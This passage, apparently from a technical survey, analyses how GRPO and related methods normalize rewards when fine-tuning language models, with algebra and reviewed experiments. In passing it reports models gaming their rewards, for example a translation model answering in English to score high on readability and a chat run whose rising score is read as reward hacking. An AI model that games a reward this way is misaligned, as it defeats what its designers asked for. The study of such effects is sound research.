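They first prove that the group estimator is biased. They model each reward as a fixed value plus normally distributed noise, and show that a response's expected advantage does not equal its noise. Part of the difference is only a change of units, which would remain even if they divided by the exact, known spread. The more substantial part arises because each response affects its own divisor. An unusually good response widens the spread of its group and so shrinks its own advantage. In a batch of 1,024, one response hardly changes the spread, so this effect nearly vanishes.

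They also argue that the advantage explodes when a group's rewards are nearly equal, because the standard deviation approaches zero. No advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, so "explodes" is too strong, but the multiplier does keep growing until the stabilizer caps it. This is how a bonus of 0.05 produces a full-sized advantage. Lastly, they expect a model to overfit to easy prompts if it is trained to beat other answers to the same prompt.

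Their experiments cover several kinds of training:

- For general chat, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts with a learned reward model. The pure batch version, with one response per prompt, scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark with 832 tokens per answer. GRPO, with four responses per prompt, scored 46.8 with 860 tokens. GRPO's reward rose faster, but so did its distance from the starting model, which they read as a sign of reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answers).
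- To test overfitting, they trained on just 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and tested on the 2025 one. GRPO reached 95.0 percent on the training questions and 0.0 on the new ones. The batch version reached 71.0 and 2.5. With 16 attempts per question, the scores on the new questions were 0.4 and 40.0.
- On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the batch version averaged 62.1 against GRPO's 55.7. GRPO kept up on puzzles with two or three people and fell behind from four upwards.
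- Training a mathematics model with no earlier fine-tuning gave a mixed result. The batch version scored 21.0 against 19.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.5 against 59.2 on another competition set, but 72.0 against 73.0 on problems like those it had trained on.
- In a task where a 7-billion-parameter model solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python, the hybrid averaged 24.1 over five competitions, GRPO 22.6 and PPO 21.9. About 70 percent of the hybrid's lead over GRPO came from one competition, AIME 2025, and GRPO was ahead on AIME 2024.

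Several of these comparisons changed more than the divisor. The chat runs differed in the number of responses per prompt, and the Python runs differed in how the code estimated drift from the starting model. In the 30-question test, GRPO had fitted the training questions far more closely. A fairer comparison would stop GRPO at 71 percent on those questions and then test it on the new ones. The results mostly favour batch statistics, but none of the tests included a small style bonus, so only the algebra supports the claim that batch division protects λ.

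Hu and colleagues also cite later supporting work, including the *Tricks or Traps* ablations and ScaleRL, which found a slight advantage for batch normalization in ablations at a scale of 16,000 GPU-hours.

### A test with a length penalty

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to style rewards in *DLER*, an NVIDIA study of how to shorten a model's reasoning. They penalized length by truncation, giving a reward of zero to any response longer than 4,000 tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem, once with GRPO and once with the hybrid, which they call batch-wise normalization. Every ten steps they measured accuracy and response length on AIME 2024.

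Both runs shortened the responses. GRPO's accuracy kept falling, while the hybrid's began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 percent higher than GRPO's at roughly the same length. Getting back to the original model's accuracy took two further changes: a looser limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens and the removal of tied groups. The full recipe scored 55.6 percent with 3,230 tokens per answer, compared with the original model's 55.4 percent with 13,241.

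They attribute the difference to variance. Cutting responses off makes rewards vary more within a prompt, which they say makes the group estimate more biased. They report an average variance of 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit and 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit. Those figures must measure something other than the plain variance of 0-or-1 rewards, which never exceeds 0.27 in a group of 16.

Truncation also differs from the running example in that it replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. There is therefore no λ, and a group in which every response gets zero contributes no training signal under either method. With only two reward values and 16 responses, the group's standard deviation varies by a factor of about two between the most lopsided group and an evenly split one. Dividing by it can't turn a gap of 0.05 into a gap of 2 here, so this test supports batch division for a different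 reason from the one that matters for small bonuses. The test is also only one comparison on one model, and 3 percent of AIME 2024 is about one of its 30 questions.

### The charge for drifting from the starting model

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting from the starting model. The effect of a bonus therefore depends on its size relative to both the task reward and this penalty. Keeping the bonus in proportion to the task reward does not guarantee that it stays in proportion to the penalty.

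Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying the reward by a constant c while leaving β alone has the same effect as dividing β by c. The reason lies in the form of the best policy under the penalty, which is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Among equally correct answers, this multiplies the odds of having the right tags by exp(λ/β). If λ = 0.05, β = 0.05 (the value Huang and colleagues used), and the starting model tags half its answers, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so 73 percent of answers have tags at the optimum. The penalty limits the effect of the bonus, as a designer might want for a minor preference, but has almost no effect on the pull toward correct answers, which earn a reward of 1.

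If the code divides the reward by the batch's standard deviation before subtracting the penalty, the bonus becomes 0.10 at 50 percent accuracy, and the best policy tags 88 percent of answers. At 90 percent accuracy it tags 97 percent, and at 99 percent accuracy nearly all of them. These figures treat the divisor as fixed, though in a real run it changes with the model. Dividing makes the bonus larger relative to the penalty, and more so at the two higher accuracies, even though λ and β stay the same.

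If the code subtracts the penalty before rescaling the total, both terms scale together and the optimum stays at 73 percent. The pure batch version of REINFORCE++ works this way, as does the optional reward whitening in the early PPO code, except for its effect on the mean.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the opposite order. Meta whitened the reward model's scores before subtracting the penalty, partly to balance the two, and set β to 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. For a single learned score, this order keeps the effect of β consistent, as Ziegler and colleagues intended with their normalization. When the score is the sum of a task reward and a bonus, whitening lets the bonus outgrow the penalty whenever the task reward stops varying.

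Many newer systems, including GRPO and the hybrid version of REINFORCE++, add the penalty to the loss as a separate term rather than including it in the reward. Rescaling the advantages then leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as whitening before subtracting the penalty. When the responses in a GRPO group earn equal rewards except that half are tagged and receive a 0.05 bonus, normalization turns that bonus into an advantage gap of 2, forty times its nominal size, while the penalty stays the same. *SeeUPO* shows that batch scaling preserves the optimum, but that result does not carry over to a loss with a separate penalty of fixed size.

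The penalty may also explain why Hu and colleagues found that their pure batch version does best with rewards of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Whitening alone would give identical advantages for both scales. When the reward includes a penalty, the wider scale halves the penalty's size relative to the gap between the two rewards.

### Small and uniform batches

Batch whitening prevents the style bonus's weight, λ, from being magnified only if the task reward varies enough within the batch. A batch with one prompt is just a group, and a batch of a few easy prompts behaves much like a group.

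Minibatches can cause this even when the full batch is large. PPO code often splits each batch into smaller parts, and the early code whitened rewards within each part. *Llama 2* used batches of 512 responses and minibatches of 64, and these sizes illustrate the difference. Suppose that accuracy is 99 percent and errors fall at random. A batch of 512 almost always contains some wrong answers, and the tags have a weight of about 0.49. A minibatch of 64 has no wrong answers 53 percent of the time, and the weight is then 2. The average weight across minibatches is about 1.2.

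A large batch can also lack variation because its prompts are too alike in difficulty, as when a curriculum groups easy problems together or when the model has mastered most of the data late in training. In DLER's runs with truncation, nearly half the prompts had zero reward on all 16 responses at the start, and later close to 40 percent had all 16 correct. Those shares still leave a usable divisor. If the remaining groups also become lopsided, the divisor keeps falling and the weight of a bonus rises toward its tied-group value, even if the settings stay the same.

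## Normalizing each reward component separately

A small bonus can count for too much, but designers who add several rewards together also report the reverse problem, where one reward varies so widely that the others barely affect the advantage. A common remedy is per-component normalization, in which the code divides the correctness and tag rewards by their own standard deviations before adding them. If a designer wants tags to count for a twentieth of a correct answer, the outcome depends on whether the code multiplies by λ before or after that division.

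### When one reward drowns the others

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, turn the complaint into a theorem. When GRPO normalizes a sum of rewards over a large group, the correlation between one reward Rᵢ and the advantage is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ, so a reward's influence depends on how much of the spread it supplies.

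In the half-correct group of eight from the earlier table, the correlation is 0.999 for correctness and 0.05 for tags. A designer who sets λ to 0.05 is asking for this imbalance. The imbalance described by the theorem is a fault only when nobody chose the spreads, for example when two learned scorers happen to have different scales.

MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group and adds the results. With K uncorrelated rewards, each one then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three.

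The clearest experiment used two rewards to train models to translate English into Japanese. One was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The jReadability scores varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English and received a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 35.6 percent of the time. The rate was 42.6 percent for Dr. GRPO, which uses the mean-only advantage, and 68.8 percent for MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO also did best with two other models on Japanese and with both models tested on Chinese.

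Readability is similar to a style bonus, and here it dominated because it had a larger spread than accuracy, not because of tied groups. A designer who had measured both spreads could have given readability a smaller weight.

Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which a program chose among 50 options of fixed quality. Three rewards measured that quality with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 (the second also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it). GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The test involved no trade-off between aims, though, because on average the options have the same order under all three rewards. Normalizing helped because the reward with the smallest spread was also the most accurate. When a small spread is only noise, as with the tone judge described earlier, dividing by it magnifies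 the noise.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured the imbalance in the gradient. They trained models without an answer key, using two signals: the share of sampled answers that agreed with a response's own answer, and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. When they added the two before normalizing, self-certainty contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as agreement did, and accuracy suffered. Normalizing each signal first removed the imbalance, but training still degenerated around step 240 unless they also penalized a small set of tokens.

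### Different results with the same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, raise another objection to adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can pass or fail two checks, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. They argue that the second case should produce a stronger signal because one response passed both checks. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each check separately. The table uses the sample standard deviation, as they do, and leaves out GDPO's later batch step.

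| Totals | GRPO | Mean-only | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.50, +0.50 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.00, +1.00 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.50, +0.50 | −0.71, +0.71 |

The mean-only advantage also separates these cases. Liu and colleagues reply that with more responses or more rewards, it produces only slightly more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO, while GDPO produces many more. But this count is a weak argument, because adding random numbers to the rewards would also raise it.

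*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026), an Apple paper on image captioning, extends the objection to continuous rewards. It proves that GRPO gives two responses to the same prompt the same advantage if their summed rewards are equal, even if the components differ, whereas separate normalization generally gives them different advantages. But a designer who sets λ to 0.05 has already chosen how to trade one reward against another, and by that choice two responses with equal totals are equally good. Giving them different advantages is an improvement only if the designer didn't intend the weighted sum as an exact measure of quality.

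One of the GDPO paper's own examples also fails when the rewards have equal weights. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. Each reward does produce non-zero advantages, but those from the second reward are the negatives of those from the first, so they cancel when the code adds them. Unequal weights would prevent this.

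### Where the weight enters

GDPO has three steps. The code first normalizes each reward within its group, then multiplies each result by a weight and adds them:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

Last, it whitens these sums over the whole batch.

In the running example, suppose the designer sets the tag reward to 0.05 for the right tags and 0 otherwise, and leaves both weights at 1. If half the responses in a group have the right tags, the standard deviation of that reward is 0.025, and normalization turns the two values into +1 and −1, whatever the size of the bonus. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any reward by a positive constant leaves MO-GRPO's ordering of responses unchanged, which they count as an advantage because nobody has to tune scales. For a small bonus it is a hazard,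 because setting the reward to 0.05 doesn't keep its influence small. The hazard is wider than in GRPO, since λ cancels in every group in which tags vary and not only in tied groups.

If the tag reward is 1 or 0 and the code multiplies it by 0.05 after normalizing, normalization doesn't cancel the weight. These are the effective weights of the tags in groups of eight, before the batch step.

| Group | GRPO on the sum, λ = 0.05 | Separate, 0.05 inside the reward | Separate, 0.05 applied afterwards |
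|---|---|---|---|
| Half correct, half with tags | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Half correct, seven with tags | 0.10 | 3.02 | 0.15 |
| All correct, half with tags | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| All correct, one with tags | 3.02 | 3.02 | 0.15 |

The middle column also describes an unweighted sum of a correctness check and a format check. In the first group, both checks have an effective weight of 2.00, so they count equally. A correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with tags both get zero. Adding an unweighted length check makes correctness one of three terms that count equally. If half the responses pass each check, a correct answer that fails both style checks gets +1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a wrong answer that passes both gets +1.

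In the last column, the tags stay near a twentieth of correctness in both tied and untied groups. The same method also fixes the earlier example, in which the model learned a style that lowers accuracy on hard prompts under group normalization. With a weight of 0.02 applied after separate normalization, the style's total over all prompts is −0.04 before the batch step, and training removes the style. Training favors the style only if the weight exceeds 0.041, close to the raw reward's threshold of 0.04. If the 0.02 weight is instead applied inside the reward, before normalization, the total is +1.92, compared with +1.53 under GRPO.

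Liu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Joarder and colleagues all apply their weights after normalizing. However, Joarder and colleagues combine the agreement signal with a 0.1 bonus for putting the answer in a box, then normalize the sum as one component. Within that component, the 0.1 behaves like any bonus under GRPO, and normalization could magnify it to full size if the completions tied on agreement but differed in boxing. This can happen only if the parser can read unboxed answers or if no answer in the group can be parsed.

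The batch step keeps the size of the advantages steady. Without it, four uncorrelated rewards with weights of 1 would produce advantages about twice as large as one reward does, because each adds 1 to the variance of the sum. Liu and colleagues found that some runs without this step failed to converge. Like the hybrid method in the previous section, the step preserves the ratio between the weights of tags and correctness, but the absolute weight of the tags rises as more groups become tied on correctness.

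### A check that nearly every response passes

Normalizing a reward by its own standard deviation gives a response the largest score, positive or negative, when almost every other response gets the opposite result. For example, if 15 of 16 responses have the right tags, the tag reward has a mean of 15/16 and a standard deviation of 0.242. The response without the tags gets −0.9375/0.242, or about −3.9, and each of the others gets about +0.26. If 8 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct response gets +1 for correctness and each incorrect one gets −1. A correct response without the tags therefore gets +1 for correctness and −3.9 for tags.

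| Response | Number | Sum first, equal weights | Separate, equal weights | Separate, tags weighted 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right tags | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 | +1.01 |
| Correct, wrong tags | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 | +0.81 |
| Wrong, right tags | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.99 |

With equal weights, adding the rewards before normalizing gives the untagged correct answer the same score as a wrong one. Normalizing each reward separately before adding gives it by far the lowest score in the group. If the style bonus is given a weight of 0.05 after normalization, the untagged correct answer is again among the high-scoring responses.

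The push from the whole group is less extreme than that −2.87. Bay and Yearick's formula for two-valued rewards gives tags a coefficient of 0.24 and correctness 0.50 with separate normalization. With raw, undivided rewards, the coefficients would be 0.059 and 0.25. Separate normalization therefore roughly doubles the strength of the tags relative to correctness, from about a quarter to about half, and concentrates much of the tags' effect on one response.

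The same arithmetic can also favour correctness. On a hard question where one answer in 16 is right and half the responses have tags, the correct answer gets +3.9 for being correct, while each response gets only +1 for having tags or −1 for lacking them. Which reward has the larger effect depends on which one the model masters first. Models often learn a format within a few dozen steps, so for much of training nearly all responses are likely to pass the format check, and the few that fail get a large penalty.

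### A format reward that needed the help

The tool-calling test in *GDPO* is the main experiment on format rewards. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call external tools such as search functions, using 4,000 examples, four responses per question and 100 training steps. The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference. The researchers tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged five runs for each method. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

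| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by less, 40.9 to 39.2 percent on accuracy and 82.2 to 81.6 percent on format.

The most surprising result is the zero, which Liu and colleagues attribute to instability from removing the division. A more specific explanation may be that the division enlarges the signal from tied groups, where only format differs. If GRPO learned the format mostly from those groups, removing the division would take away most of the training signal for it. The test doesn't isolate this cause, and removing the division also changed the size of every update, since a reward that runs from −3 to 3 can give raw advantages well above 1.

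The designers wanted the model to follow the format in this experiment. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, and GDPO with equal weights gave the two rewards equal influence. This also raised accuracy by 2.6 points. The experiment is good evidence that GDPO can restore the influence of a reward that a larger one had outweighed in the sum. It provides little evidence about whether GDPO can keep a deliberately small bonus small, because no run included one.

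### Accuracy against a 4,000-token limit

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues used rewards on the same scale, 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. They also adopted several changes to sampling and the loss that earlier work had introduced.

With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods. Correctness fell at the same time because the model shortened its answers before it had learned to solve the problems briefly. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO. Under GRPO, it recovered less and started to decline after about 400 steps, when the longest responses in each batch also began to grow again.

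The table gives results on AIME, with 16 attempts per question. "Over limit" is the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training: accuracy, over limit | GRPO: accuracy, over limit | GDPO: accuracy, over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

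GDPO improved length control more consistently than accuracy. Across three models and five test sets, it kept more responses within the length limit in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, and five of the ten improvements came from the smallest model.

Separate normalization would produce that pattern when nearly every response passes the length check. After step 100, almost every response met the limit, so a group often had only one or two that were too long. In a group of 16, a single overlong response gets about −3.9 for length alone under separate normalization. If the rewards are added before normalizing, that response gets only −0.88 when it is correct and half the group's answers are right. This doesn't explain the better accuracy. Neither method stopped the model from learning the easier goal first, since the length reward still rose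 rapidly early in training. Liu and colleagues also tried smaller weights on length and a length reward conditioned on correctness, which are better discussed with the other evidence on conditioned bonuses.

Their coding test gave a similar result. It rewarded programs for passing test cases, for being short if fully correct, and for running without errors. Models trained with GRPO and GDPO passed similar shares of test cases. On one benchmark, CodeContests, both passed 65.6 percent, but the GDPO model's programs crashed or failed to compile less often (2.5 against 3.9 percent) and exceeded the length limit less often (15.8 against 19.3 percent). The secondary goals gained most, as expected from a method that raises weak reward components to the same scale as the others.

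### Normalizing quality among correct answers only

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use separate normalization in *PAPO* so that the model can learn from tied groups. In mathematics training, they wanted it to learn which solutions had the better reasoning when every solution in a group was correct.

PAPO computes two advantages and adds them at equal weight. The outcome advantage is the ordinary GRPO advantage, based on whether each answer is right or wrong. For the process advantage, another language model scores the reasoning in each correct solution 0, 0.5 or 1. The code then normalizes these scores over the correct responses alone. Wrong answers get a process advantage of zero, as does a correct answer if it is the only one.

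They also measured how ties build up during training. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent. PAPO held it at about 44 percent. Bay and Yearick's average was a snapshot over a collection of problems, whereas this measurement follows the share through one run. A small tag bonus in that GRPO run would have set the advantages in more and more otherwise tied groups, as long as tags still varied within them.

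With PAPO, the model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 51.3 percent. With GRPO, it peaked at 46.3 percent and ended at 43.0. Over five models and six benchmarks, with three seeds each, PAPO did better in 28 of 30 comparisons. Applying a weight of 0.5 to the process advantage after normalization lowered OlympiadBench accuracy by about 3 points. Multiplying the process score by correctness and normalizing once gave 46.7 percent, barely above GRPO, and normalizing process scores over all responses gave 49.6 percent.

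Comparing reasoning scores only among correct answers keeps every correct answer above the wrong ones in groups of eight, PAPO's default, but not always in larger groups. If 10 of 16 responses are correct and one of those has a lower reasoning score than the other nine, its process advantage of −3.00 brings its total to 0.77 − 3.00 = −2.23, while a wrong answer gets −1.29.

Tan and colleagues then replaced the reasoning score with worse signals and kept the rest of the training the same. Of the papers discussed here, *PAPO* therefore comes closest to directly testing the effect of magnifying a surface feature.

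| Signal added to correctness | Peak on OlympiadBench | At step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Reasoning score, correct answers only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score with three levels, correct answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random score with five levels, correct answers only | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Response length, correct answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Response length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

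With normalized random scores, accuracy ended about 5 points below GRPO's, even though the scores were never used to rank a correct answer against a wrong one. With the length signal, accuracy rose above GRPO's before falling below it, so an early gain can be misleading. When wrong answers could earn the length advantage too, the model nearly stopped solving problems.

These signals had the same nominal weight as correctness, so the table shows the risk of adding a normalized style score with no weight, or of applying the weight before normalization. It does not show the effect of a 0.05 weight applied after normalization. GRPO's summed reward creates similar pressure in tied groups but not in mixed ones, so it could well do less damage.

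### Four runs that failed

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The reward covered answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. He normalized these five components separately, using his own variant, which shares the name GDPO with NVIDIA's method but is not the same. None of the four versions he tried beat his earlier system, which normalized a single combined reward and rewarded good search behaviour only when the answer was right.

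These four runs provide little evidence. One person ran them all on one task, and at least one failed for a reason unrelated to normalization. The first run has no measured best score, the second was unstable or crashed, the third ran out of memory around step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma offers two explanations. One is that the five rewards were too closely related, since a thorough search improves accuracy and grounding but also costs more, so the separate signals partly cancelled. An ordinary sum has the same conflict, and separate normalization makes it worse only by raising cost to the same scale as accuracy. His other explanation, that the accuracy signal was diluted, fits the algebra better. With five uncorrelated rewards at equal weight, accuracy has a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage, and four of the five terms don't directly reward correct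 answers.

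## Deciding whether to divide by the standard deviation

Per-component normalization changes what the code divides by, but a designer can also skip the division and only subtract the mean. With this mean-only advantage, two responses that did equally well on the task, one with the right tags and one without, differ by exactly 0.05 in every group. However, updates are smaller and, in some experiments, learning is slower.

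### The bonus without the division

The table compares the two rules in groups of eight. Each entry measures how strongly the whole group pushes the model toward correctness or toward tags. It is calculated with the coefficient from Bay and Yearick's formula, extended here to two rewards.

| Group | Correctness, divided | Tags, divided | Correctness, mean-only | Tags, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
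| Half correct, half of each kind with tags | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| All correct, half with tags | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| All correct, one with tags | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.0055 |

Without the division, the tag bonus in an all-correct group affects the update one-twentieth as much as correctness does in a half-correct group, as the designer intended. Subtracting only the mean also trains away the style that lowered accuracy in the earlier example, because the update follows the raw reward. Unlike batch whitening, it does not increase the weight of the bonus as errors become rare.

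A bonus also has to stay in proportion to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which GRPO adds to the loss separately. The mean-only advantage nearly preserves this proportion. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's mean gives the same result as subtracting the average of the other responses and then multiplying by (G − 1)/G. In groups of eight, the reward therefore counts for seven-eighths of its nominal size against the penalty. In the earlier case with λ and β both at 0.05, this factor lowers the share of answers that the best policy tags from 73 percent to 71 percent.

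### Extra weight for very easy and very hard questions

Liu and colleagues made the best-known case against the division in the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO. They start from the training objective, which is the average reward. Its gradient is the average, over sampled responses, of each response's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves that average unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the response, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The derivation never divides by the standard deviation, σ. Code that does so multiplies each question's gradient by 1/σ, so it optimizes something other than the average reward.

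They call the effect a question-level difficulty bias. When a model gets nearly every answer to a question right, or nearly every answer wrong, the rewards hardly vary and the question gets a larger weight. Bay and Yearick calculate the weights for right-or-wrong rewards. If p is the chance of success, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a question the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. Summing these weights as p rises gives the quantity that GRPO with large groups maximizes,

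$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p},$$

a result they credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. It is the same curve as the (2/π) arcsin √p mentioned earlier, on a different scale. Raising p from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.10 to it, going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.19, and going from 95 to 100 percent adds 0.45. For the plain average reward, each of these steps is worth the same 0.05.

Both quantities are highest when the model solves every question, so the choice between them affects only which improvements the model makes first, or which it favors when two questions require conflicting changes. To measure the effect, Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems for which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate was known from 64 attempts each. With very large groups, problems with a success rate below 10 or above 90 percent would supply 13.9 percent of the total gradient without the division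 and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 percent. The shift is smaller with groups of eight because the most extreme problems usually produce tied groups, which contribute nothing when the reward is only right or wrong.

A tag bonus removes that damping because tied groups now contribute. The division multiplies their small reward differences by the largest factors, such as 40 in an all-correct group with half the responses tagged, compared with 2 or 3 in a mixed group of eight. The magnified style bonus is thus an extreme case of the difficulty bias, and the modest shares measured with right-or-wrong rewards understate it.

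Extra weight on hard questions may help with the task itself. After 150 steps in Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, each of the 6,000 simulated problems had its own parameter, so progress on one could not interfere with another. The division also makes every step larger, which would explain part of the lead if both rules ran at the same learning rate.

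Dropping the division also does not remove every distortion related to difficulty. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look only at groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a question 95 percent of the time, the advantage of a correct response should be 0.05 relative to that rate. In a mixed group of eight, it is 0.145 on average, because such a group contains at least one error and its mean is therefore too low. On hard questions, correct responses get too little credit. Including tied groups, where the advantage is zero, in the average offsets most of this error. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error within mixed groups, so their result is not a reason to prefer either rule.

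### Noisy scores and wrong grades

A learned scorer adds a different problem because its rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as the response's true quality plus noise, so the variance of a group's rewards is roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group a variance of 1, even if most of its original variance was noise.

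Suppose a scorer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. Noise then makes up 1 percent of the reward variance on the first prompt and 80 percent on the second. Without division by the standard deviation, the first prompt's advantages have about 80 times the variance of the second's, so the noisy prompt has little influence. With division, both have the same variance. Li and colleagues conclude that normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

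They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a learned reward model. Some runs multiplied the quality score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group, in either phrasing or meaning. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as judge and a correction for length. The last two columns count how many answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

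| Reward | Win rate, divided | Win rate, mean-only | Distinct answers, divided | Distinct answers, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrases | 48.5% | 53.8% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every figure in the table. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, the third reward did slightly worse without the division (68.8 percent, against 69.7 percent with it), a gap well within the margin of error. On mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

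The table supports the noise argument, but it is weaker evidence about small bonuses. The second signal multiplied the quality score instead of adding to it, and scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, so nothing in these runs closely matches a group of all-correct answers that differ only in their tags. Diversity actually had more influence without the division. The noise argument also applies more to noisy style scores, such as the tone judge's in the earlier example, than to tags, which a program checks without error.

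The same mechanism operates under a plain correctness reward when the grader makes a mistake. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, a study of agents that use software tools, Sakib (2026) considers eight correct responses, one of which is wrongly marked incorrect. With division by the sample standard deviation, that response gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 each. If the grader wrongly fails 2 percent of correct answers, 15 percent of all-correct groups of eight contain at least one such error. The share rises to 34 percent at a 5 percent error rate and 57 percent at a 10 percent error rate.

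Leaving out the division helps less here than it does with tags. Without it, the mistaken grade still gives the response an advantage of −0.875, because the grader took away a full point of reward. The division only multiplies this by 2.8. Sakib notes that without normalization, such random errors add noise but do not bias the gradient, because they lower the expected reward of every correct answer by the same proportion. A tag bonus, however, favours the same kind of response in every tied group, so more samples do not average it away.

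### Tests on easy and hard problems

If small standard deviations cause the problem, removing the division should matter most on easy data, where nearly all rewards are the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* by training Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on separate sets of 5,000 easy and 5,000 harder problems. Each batch had 128 prompts, with eight responses to each. On the easy set, the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly, and training without the division was more stable and gave higher accuracy. On the harder set, the standard deviation stayed high and the division made little difference.

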